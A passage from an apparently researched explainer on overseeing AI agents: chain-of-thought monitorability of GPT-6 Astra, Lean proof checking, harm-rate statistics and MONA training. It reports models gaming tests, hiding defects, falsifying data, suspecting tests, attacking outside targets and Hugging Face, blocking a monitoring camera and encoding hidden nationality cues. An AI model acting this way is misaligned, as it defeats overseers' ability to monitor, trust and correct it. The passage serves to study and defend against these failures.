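The method partly repaired all three damaged models. For the model trained to be brief, it recovered 56.3% of the lost score on science questions while keeping 80.2% of the savings in length, but it recovered only 23.6% on competition mathematics. The programming model gamed the tests in 26.6% of cases, down from 86.3%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those. The model that had learned to hide defects denied them in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Without the penalty for changing meanings, the programming monitor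 caught more of the gaming (54.5%), but it also falsely flagged 20.1% of honest programs, compared with 3.9% with the penalty.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers deliberately introduced the models' faults, and nobody knows whether the method would work on faults that arise by accident in a much stronger agent. A model can also earn the reward without giving reasons, since "I will recommend the sedative" predicts the recommendation perfectly without explaining it.

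### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability.

Most of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which were sometimes empty and often lacked the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the difference mostly disappeared, with a few exceptions. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent medical reason in its chain of thought. Yet it acknowledged the patient's opinion in its final answers more often than Sol had.

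Astra can also do much more without writing. The UK's AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve in a single run through the network with a 50% success rate, rating difficulty by roughly how long a person would need. Astra could solve problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure, but even half that would be a large increase. The argument that hard reasoning has to pass through text still holds, but it is less reassuring now that Astra can do more tasks without writing.

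OpenAI also tested how well the models followed instructions about the chain of thought itself, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. When the chains were about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could also shape it to mislead, though it won't necessarily do so. In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes avoided detection by monitors when told to, but it could not hide long reasoning. When OpenAI had it secretly work on mathematics problems that took it at least 1,000 tokens to solve, a monitor that saw everything always detected the work.

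### The dispute over Astra's design

Two days before the release, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, wrote that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Several other critics told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies copied the technique and took it further, they might end up with models whose reasoning nobody could read.

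OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that monitoring might well get harder, but for reasons that did not depend on design changes. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that such changes do not explain why Astra controls its chain of thought better. That statement does not cover whether they explain how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, which looping would be most likely to affect. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence fits a design with greater depth. As of October, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed that Astra uses looping, according to Davies and Bearman.

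*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November by OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026), presents evidence that partly supports each side. Some design changes improve reasoning without text, but so does making a model better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. If they are right, a ban on looping would slow the decline in monitorability but not stop it.

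### Better behaved but harder to read

OpenAI released Astra because it regards a model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. Its best evidence comes from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI replayed the start of each task in a simulation and had Astra and Sol each continue from there. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. It flagged neither model for acting on a broader harmful plan.

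This evidence is limited because it comes from a monitor, and Astra is harder to monitor. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra's misbehaviour was less than half its rate for Sol's, the improvement would not be real. The gap is probably smaller than that, because a deleted file is visible whatever the model writes about it, and monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. But actions reveal little about some kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research, which looks the same from outside as a model that is bad at it.

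Astra's reasoning also suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra's output so often mentioned being tested and there was so little time.

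AISI found worse behaviour when it gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the rules excluded the internet more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. Investigators could read Astra's reasoning, which showed that it had considered what the rules allowed in every run AISI examined for this, and that it often went ahead anyway.

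Critics made a similar point about an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the attack if it had been running.

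Astra may well be the safer model to use today, and OpenAI's figures support that view. The critics are right that a good record is a poor substitute for readable reasoning, because developers rely on that reasoning to find out why a model behaved well and whether it would do so elsewhere. OpenAI accepts much of this. It says it will not let readability decline further beyond some limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it does not say where the limit is.

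### Other developers and proposed disclosures

The decline extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind has said that its Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, although it describes the chain of thought as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Argon controls its chain of thought no better than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro at a given length. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain of thought slightly better than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models. Davies and Bearman collected these statements from the companies' reports and found that each of the five disclosures they propose had been made by at least one of the three companies, but no company had made all five. The companies also use different tests, so outsiders cannot compare their results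 directly.

In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including unreleased internal prototypes. Companies would also run stress tests, in which they train or prompt a model to keep its reasoning out of the text, and let outside experts review the results. Each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability.

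Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. Anthropic has warned that details of a model's design are at high risk of leaking, and competitors could use raw chains of thought to train their own models. Redwood Research suggests that outsiders could verify a depth figure without seeing the design by interviewing employees, provided that employees could also alert them to false figures. Several developers have already given the evaluator METR access to raw chains of thought.

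Publicity alone may not change much. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. OpenAI reported it, drew heavy criticism, and released the model anyway. In Europe, a code of practice also calls for a report to the EU's AI Office.

Most of these disclosures depend on having text to read. An agent trained without human data, like the one Ineffable Intelligence's investor describes, might produce no text for the legibility and faithfulness scores to measure. Shah and Farquhar write that Google DeepMind's safety team is already preparing for a time when it can no longer read models' reasoning. If that happens, they expect to rely next on AI control, which means monitoring and limiting what a model does in case it is working against its overseers.

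## Checking results without following the reasoning

An overseer who cannot read an agent's reasoning may still be able to check its results, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X a short formula he had found with the company's Claude Fable model. The formula disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem whose first version dates from 1884, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026).

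The conjecture concerns functions made from polynomials, which might take in three numbers and give out three more. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches space near each point. Many mathematicians suspected that if the determinant was the same non-zero number everywhere, the function had to be reversible, so no two inputs could share an output. Alpöge's function turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

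(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the function's determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer can confirm in moments. The rest can be checked by hand. The inputs (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) both give (0, 2, 0), so the function is not reversible. In the first input x is 0, which reduces the three outputs to z + 4y², y and 0, and −16 + 4 × 4 is 0. Mathematicians had failed to find such a function for decades, but a student can check this one in a few minutes without knowing how Claude arrived at it.

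One counterexample can refute a general claim, but checking examples can't prove a claim that covers infinitely many cases. Someone has to check the argument for it, and an AI's argument may run to thousands of pages.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker does this job mechanically. The one behind most of the recent results is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The user first writes a formal statement, in which every term has an exact definition. Here is a small one in ordinary words:

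- Definition: a whole number n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = k + k.
- Statement: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.

The proof is a sequence of steps:

1. Since a and b are even, there are whole numbers i and j such that a = i + i and b = j + j.
2. So a + b = (i + i) + (j + j).
3. Reordering the sum gives a + b = (i + j) + (i + j).
4. So a + b is even, with i + j as the k in the definition.

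Lean permits only certain kinds of step, such as applying a definition, replacing something with its equal, or using a theorem that already has a proof. Step 3 uses theorems about the order of addition from Mathlib, a library of proofs that Lean's users share. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules. If step 3 ended in (i + j) + (i + i), no rule would produce that line, and the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel runs the same check whether a student or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

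Mathematicians wanted help checking proofs before AI wrote them. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked specialists in formal proof to check one of his arguments because nobody else knew the subject well enough. They confirmed it after half a year, as Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts.

Anyone who relies on Lean still has to trust a few things. A user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The American Institute of Mathematics, for instance, has a list of open problems in Lean that states the Riemann hypothesis in one line, followed by "sorry". A "sorry" left in a minor result leaves the same gap in everything built on it. A user can also add an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. The software company noze points out in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that a single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so reviewers can catch extra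 ones quickly.

The kernel may also have bugs, as Lean's has had. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, because two versions are unlikely to share a bug. This matters more when AI systems write the proofs, since a system rewarded for every accepted proof would also be rewarded for exploiting a bug in the kernel.

### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

DeepMind's AlphaProof handles a proof much as AlphaGo handles a game. The position is whatever it still has to prove, and a move is one proof step. The proof checker Lean carries out the step and returns an error or a list of what is left to prove. A neural network suggests steps and estimates future reward. Each step subtracts one point from the reward, so an estimate of −12 corresponds to about twelve more steps. A search tries the promising steps, and when it reaches a proof that Lean accepts, training makes the network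 more likely to suggest those steps again, without a person rating any of them.

AlphaProof needed far more problems to practise on than people had written in Lean. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several ways, which produced some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving a mistranslated problem. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and trained on those.

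AlphaProof and a geometry program scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, according to Marcus (2025) in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*. That was the highest possible score for a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would have earned no points. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that by May 2026 a newer system, AlphaProof Nexus, had settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and written all its proofs in Lean.

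### Three results from OpenAI

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the company had asked the model to try about 4,000 problems and that each solution took an average of three hours of computing. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs a colour. Each line between two points carries a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If all the rules are compatible, a computer can easily find the colours by choosing one for a single point and following the rules outwards. The conjecture is that when some rules conflict and there are enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a network in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can. (NP-hard problems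 almost certainly have no efficient solution.) *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explained that a proof would identify the best algorithm for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, such as wedding guests' seating preferences.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, said that OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction, according to a blog post by her husband, Aaronson. Lean accepted the proof, so other researchers could rely on the theorem before they understood the construction. The release is also a rough test of Lean's value. By the time Zvi wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs.

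In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and Lean accepted that proof too. The original Hirsch conjecture concerned polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. It held that you can get from any corner to any other by walking along at most n − d edges, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. According to Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4*, Francisco Santos published a counterexample in 43 dimensions in 2012. That left open the weaker polynomial version, which OpenAI's result disproved. It held that the number of edges needed never exceeds some polynomial in n and d. A standard method for planning deliveries or factory schedules walks along the edges of such a shape, and on some shapes even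 the shortest walk is now known to be very long.

Experts had agreed for years on what both conjectures meant, but OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory was harder to assess. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Half of a $1 million Millennium Prize problem is to prove that the theory exists, meaning that its equations define something consistent without any approximation. The other half concerns the masses of the particles it predicts. OpenAI's model had a proof in ordinary mathematical prose by 9 September and a Lean version by 16 October, according to a company statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). OpenAI then gave the material to five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross.

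The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They wrote of the 1,147-page prose version that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They relied on Lean to check the steps of the proof and used their own expertise to check the statement being proved.

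### Proving the right statement

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written. If someone mistyped the definition of an even number, so that n is even whenever n = k for some k, every number would count as even, and Lean would accept a proof that 3 + 4 is even.

Something similar happened in November 2025, when the company Harmonic announced that its AI had solved Erdős problem 124 in six hours. A proof checker had accepted the solution, but Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, pointed out that the problem had two versions and the AI had solved the easier one. The easier version came from a mistake by Erdős. He had discussed the problem in three papers but left out an important condition in two of them, and without it the problem follows from a known result, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained (quoted in Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*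 (2025)). Because of this omission, which experts had overlooked for years, the formal statement could match what Erdős wrote without matching what he meant.

The Yang–Mills proof led to a more serious dispute. Peter Woit, who writes a physics blog at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless a solver also establishes further properties. Woit does not claim to have found a false step, so Lean cannot settle the dispute. Two facts count against his harsher conclusion that the announcement was a stunt. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Edward Witten, was on the committee, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". But neither fact resolves Woit's objection based on the official description. In a later post, *The Shepherds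 Release the Flock*, he complains that the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean code matches the prose claims. Lean cannot make that check itself, but the check leaves open whether those claims are the ones the prize requires.

Reviewers can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on a statement before anyone has a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how its authors wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he and Claude had found, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Reviewers used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem it proved was identical to the statement already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew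 Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several kernels, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, because people only needed to agree on the definition and the results of the checks.

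Lean's check also doesn't cover a paper published alongside the code. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who studied the paper would have learned an argument that Lean had not checked.

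### Importance, credit and ideas

Lean accepts the theorem about even numbers as readily as the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to judge which results matter. Witten thinks the Yang–Mills proof is unlikely to change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. Another of OpenAI's October results reduced the theoretical number of steps needed to multiply large tables of numbers, which takes up much of the world's computing. But Zvi noted that nobody had yet found a case in which the new method was faster in practice.

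A proof checker also does not identify whose ideas a proof uses. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the committee said the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI seeks no academic credit for its models and asks its expert groups to make sure earlier researchers receive credit.

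Mathematicians have been slower to draw out the ideas. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof, although mathematicians believed it was correct (NPR, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Alpöge admits he has not yet mastered the mathematics around his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

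Some AI proofs turn out to have a simple core. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in 49 pages, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page (Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*). When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős's about distances between points in May 2026, nine outside mathematicians checked, shortened and explained the proof in a companion paper (The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*). An overseer can use a theorem before anyone has simplified or explained its proof, but she will not know where else its method might work.

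### Tests, simulations and repeated experiments

Most of what agents do involves no theorem. Michael Douglas points out in *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) that even in theoretical physics, most results rest on arguments that the field trusts without rigorous proof. He proposes writing some of the trusted assumptions into Lean as axioms. Lean could then confirm that a conclusion follows from them, but physicists would still need other evidence that the assumptions are true.

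Software developers can prove that some programs meet a formal specification, but they usually rely on tests. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years, so testers choose a sample and hope that the program behaves similarly on the rest.

Sometimes an overseer can check every answer, which is much safer than relying on earlier tests. If an agent writes a strange but fast program for sorting lists, a second, simple program can confirm each time that the items are in order and that none are missing. The overseer then doesn't need to understand the sorting method or worry that the next list will be unlike the ones in the tests.

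People can test a plan in a simulation, where mistakes do no harm. A home heating program could run through a thousand simulated winters overnight. But if the simulation leaves out a draughty window, a plan that passes may leave a real bedroom cold. The problem is worse if the program also learned in that simulator, because training will have favoured any plan that benefits from the simulator's errors. A second simulator, built separately, would be a better test.

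Physical experiments avoid simulation errors, but they can still give false results, and testing thousands of an agent's ideas will produce many false results. Suppose a science agent suggests 1,000 new materials, of which 10 are stronger than steel. A laboratory's strength test passes all 10, but also 5% of the others. About 50 weak materials will therefore pass, and only one in six of the materials that pass will be strong. If a second laboratory repeats the test on all 60, and its errors are independent of the first's, only two or three of the weak ones will pass again. About four in five of the remaining materials will then be strong. But if both laboratories use the same badly calibrated machine, the second test may remove none of the weak ones.

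### How many clean trials are enough

If an overseer cannot check an agent's individual actions in advance, she can look at how often it has caused harm. Suppose a health agent has given advice n times without harming anyone. If it harms people at a true rate of p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, she can set this chance to 5%:

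(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in n trials, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A single failure raises the number of trials she needs to support the same bound by more than half.

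| To show fewer than one harm in | Trials needed with no harm | Trials needed with one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A rate of one in 10,000 may still be too high. At that rate, the health agent would harm 100 people if a million used it. To be confident that the expected number of harms is below one, an overseer needs about three times as many trials without harm as there will be uses. Here that means testing the agent on three million people before release, which few developers could do.

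The trials also have to last long enough for harm to appear. Thirty thousand people could try a sleep plan at the same time, but if the plan damages their health after ten years, the overseer needs ten years of records. If her check detects only half of the harms, she needs 60,000 clean trials instead of 30,000.

Repeated test cases add less evidence than they seem to. Suppose a developer runs 100 test cases 300 times each. If the agent always responds to a case in the same way, these 30,000 runs count as only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the harm rate is 3%, not 0.01%. If the agent also updates itself every night, the overseer would have to complete all 30,000 trials in a day to have the same confidence in the current version.

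The calculation also assumes that future cases come from the same mixture as past ones. KataGo had an excellent record until attackers steered it into positions it had rarely encountered. An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test would also violate the assumption, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

### Side effects and actions that cannot be undone

Even a perfect check of an agent's result may reveal nothing about how the agent obtained it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into a computer to do so. The proof checker Lean would accept that AI's proof, so an overseer would need a separate check on the AI's actions to protect the solar system.

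A Lean source file can contain a correct proof and still run harmful code on the reviewer's computer. As a precaution, the reviewers of Alpöge's proof also checked a copy that could not run any code, according to Mint.

Checking works best when people can hold a result back until it has passed. They can hold back a theorem, a program or the design of a new material for months while they check it. With a bank transfer, there is no result to inspect until the money has moved, and by then the overseer may be unable to get it back.

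## Restricting agents to actions an overseer can approve

To prevent a bad bank transfer, an overseer has to judge it beforehand, which she can't do if she doesn't see what it is for. One approach is to train the agent so that it learns only steps whose purpose she can see. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training itself is short-sighted, so it relies on the overseer to consider the long-term effects of each step.

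### How MONA changes the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest total of present and future reward. If a task has T steps, the total for an action at step i is

ordinary: r(i) + E[ r(i+1) + r(i+2) + … + r(T) ]

where E averages over chance events. (Designers often give later rewards less weight.) MONA drops everything after the current step and adds the overseer's opinion:

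MONA: r_I(i) + r_A(i)

Here r_I is the reward for the action's immediate result. The approval, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. A high reward later in the task never trains the early action that produced it.

Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. It first writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and a rater scores them. It then writes the program, and its reward is the share of those tests that the program passes. The numbers below are invented.

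| Tests the agent writes | Rater's score | Share of tests its program will pass | First step's total, ordinary | First step's total, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied lists | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| One already sorted list, ten times | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training reinforces the repeated test, because a program that returns its input unchanged will always pass it. MONA reinforces the varied tests and, in the second step, rewards the agent for passing them. The obvious way to pass them is to sort the list.

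MONA can train the agent away from the scheme even if the rater doesn't discover it, as long as she rates the repeated test slightly lower, perhaps because it looks odd. If she gave both sets of tests 0.9, MONA wouldn't push the agent toward either, and the result would depend on which tests the model tended to write before training. If she preferred the repeated test, MONA would teach the agent to write it.

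Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of cheating multi-step reward hacking, because it needs at least two steps that achieve nothing separately. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its current reward and the overseer's approval, so it can gain by fooling the overseer within a single step. In the coding task, for example, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that people can detect cheating more easily within one step than across several, because the agent has fewer chances to mislead them or lead them into unfamiliar situations.

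The proof concerns incentives and does not rule out accidents. A first step that the overseer approves for good reasons might happen to let the agent cheat later.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used this coding task, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writing both the tests and the programs. The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards for both. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times, and later its programs just returned a constant. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs.

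The rater was another language model, instructed to check only whether the tests were valid and correct. The trivial test was both. David Lindner, a member of the team, told AI safety podcast host Filan (2025) that the rater probably also gave thorough tests higher ratings. Lindner considers this realistic, since a person would find ten copies of a test strange. But the team did not try a rater that did not reward thoroughness, so the experiment does not show how MONA would perform with one.

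In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

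The ordinary agent scored higher than that and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants, who were rejected in this data, than for Welsh applicants. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without this change.

The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the team accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

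The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent earns a point for every box, so it can earn two by blocking the camera's view first. The further ahead the training let the agent look, the more often it blocked the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the team's released data, which includes a version with a neural network. In that version, the ordinary agent ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. MONA also stopped the cheating in an agent that cheated every time at the start of training.

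In that version the approval was perfect, because the researchers computed it from the intended strategy. Heath replaced it with an estimate that a program had learned from examples, which is closer to what a real overseer could give. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, where the original experiment used about a million, and ran most settings only once. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can hardly get a box into a hole has little chance to cheat.

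In all three tasks, the researchers had planted a flaw in the reward, and agents trained the ordinary way learned to exploit it. The MONA agents therefore earned less reward but behaved better. These experiments provide little evidence about how much MONA would reduce performance in a task with a sound reward. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but that agents were too weak when the work began. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still detect and fix most cheating.

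### Approval that depends on results

MONA stops working if approval depends on the actual outcomes of the agent's actions. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model and scored the summary by the copy's loan decision. The agent learned to sway the copy with the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval from safest to riskiest. The overseer could ask whether an action would help if she had to finish the task herself. This is very safe, but it limits the agent to plans she could carry out. She could instead estimate how useful the action would be to the agent, which may be more skilled than she is. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases. She could also hand the question to a research team or to a prediction market,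 where people bet on the outcome. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier. The riskiest option is to let the agent finish the task in the real world and approve the action if the result was good, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Results can still influence approval if the overseer relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, expect the agent to score well and bet accordingly. The overseer would see a favourable forecast and approve the summary, without knowing that she was rewarding the agent for cheating.

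Filan points out that the risk is greatest when the overseer knows enough to foresee that a step will lead to a high score, but not enough to see the cheat behind it. For example, a manager might approve a new company structure because she expects large profits from it, and miss the fraud that will produce them. An overseer who did not foresee the high score would have no reason to favour the step, and one who also saw the cheat would refuse it. Lindner thinks this failure is unlikely when a person imagines a plan step by step, but accepts that a prediction market could fail this way. The problem may be more common than Lindner expects, because people often approve plans based on a forecast.

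### How far the ceiling returns

Silver and Sutton would count MONA's approval as human prejudgement. They want agents to find effective strategies that people do not understand, while the MONA researchers want to prevent agents from learning them. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes notes that the two descriptions are similar and thinks both groups are right, because creative long-term plans that people cannot follow make an agent more capable and more dangerous. He calls these effects "two sides of the same coin". He still finds MONA too limiting, regretfully, because he thinks really powerful AI will probably need long-term goals.

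The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent would find AlphaGo's move 37 difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because people did not foresee its benefits. But they point out that the reward in Go is exactly right. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy nobody understands could be a discovery or could be exploiting the error, and people may not be able to tell which. Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest for games and formal proofs, and the MONA researchers' for open-ended work such as running a business.

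An agent trained with MONA can also outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer whose approval for each action is the reward she would expect if she took over afterwards. They prove that an agent perfectly trained on this approval earns at least as much reward as she would on her own. It can do better because at every step it picks the action she values most, even if that action would not have occurred to her. Lindner points out that researchers who advise students often recognise a proposal as excellent but would never have come up with it themselves.

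Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that move 37 was beyond human approval even when AlphaGo played it. When Lee Sedol returned to the board, he thought hard about the move rather than dismissing it. Other moves invented by AI, especially in the opening, looked bad until players followed them for about ten moves, in a game of about 200. An overseer with time to look ten moves ahead might approve these. But MONA reinforces a move only if the overseer rates it above the familiar alternatives, not if she merely thinks it might be good. Redmond could not have rated move 37 that highly during the game.

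Filan suggested measuring the ceiling directly by training a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, and seeing how far the new program surpasses the one giving approval. Lindner liked the idea.

The ceiling also depends on how long a step lasts. If the health agent's step is a day, the plan of evening walks and late dinners produces little measurable benefit on the first night, so doctors who distrust the plan would keep the agent from learning it by withholding approval. If a step lasts three months, the extra 45 minutes of sleep count as an immediate result and may outweigh the doctors' doubts. But the 90 extra minutes that the tracker records for the sedative also count. A longer step lets the agent learn more from experience, whether or not the measurement is sound.

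### Approving a step whose purpose is unclear

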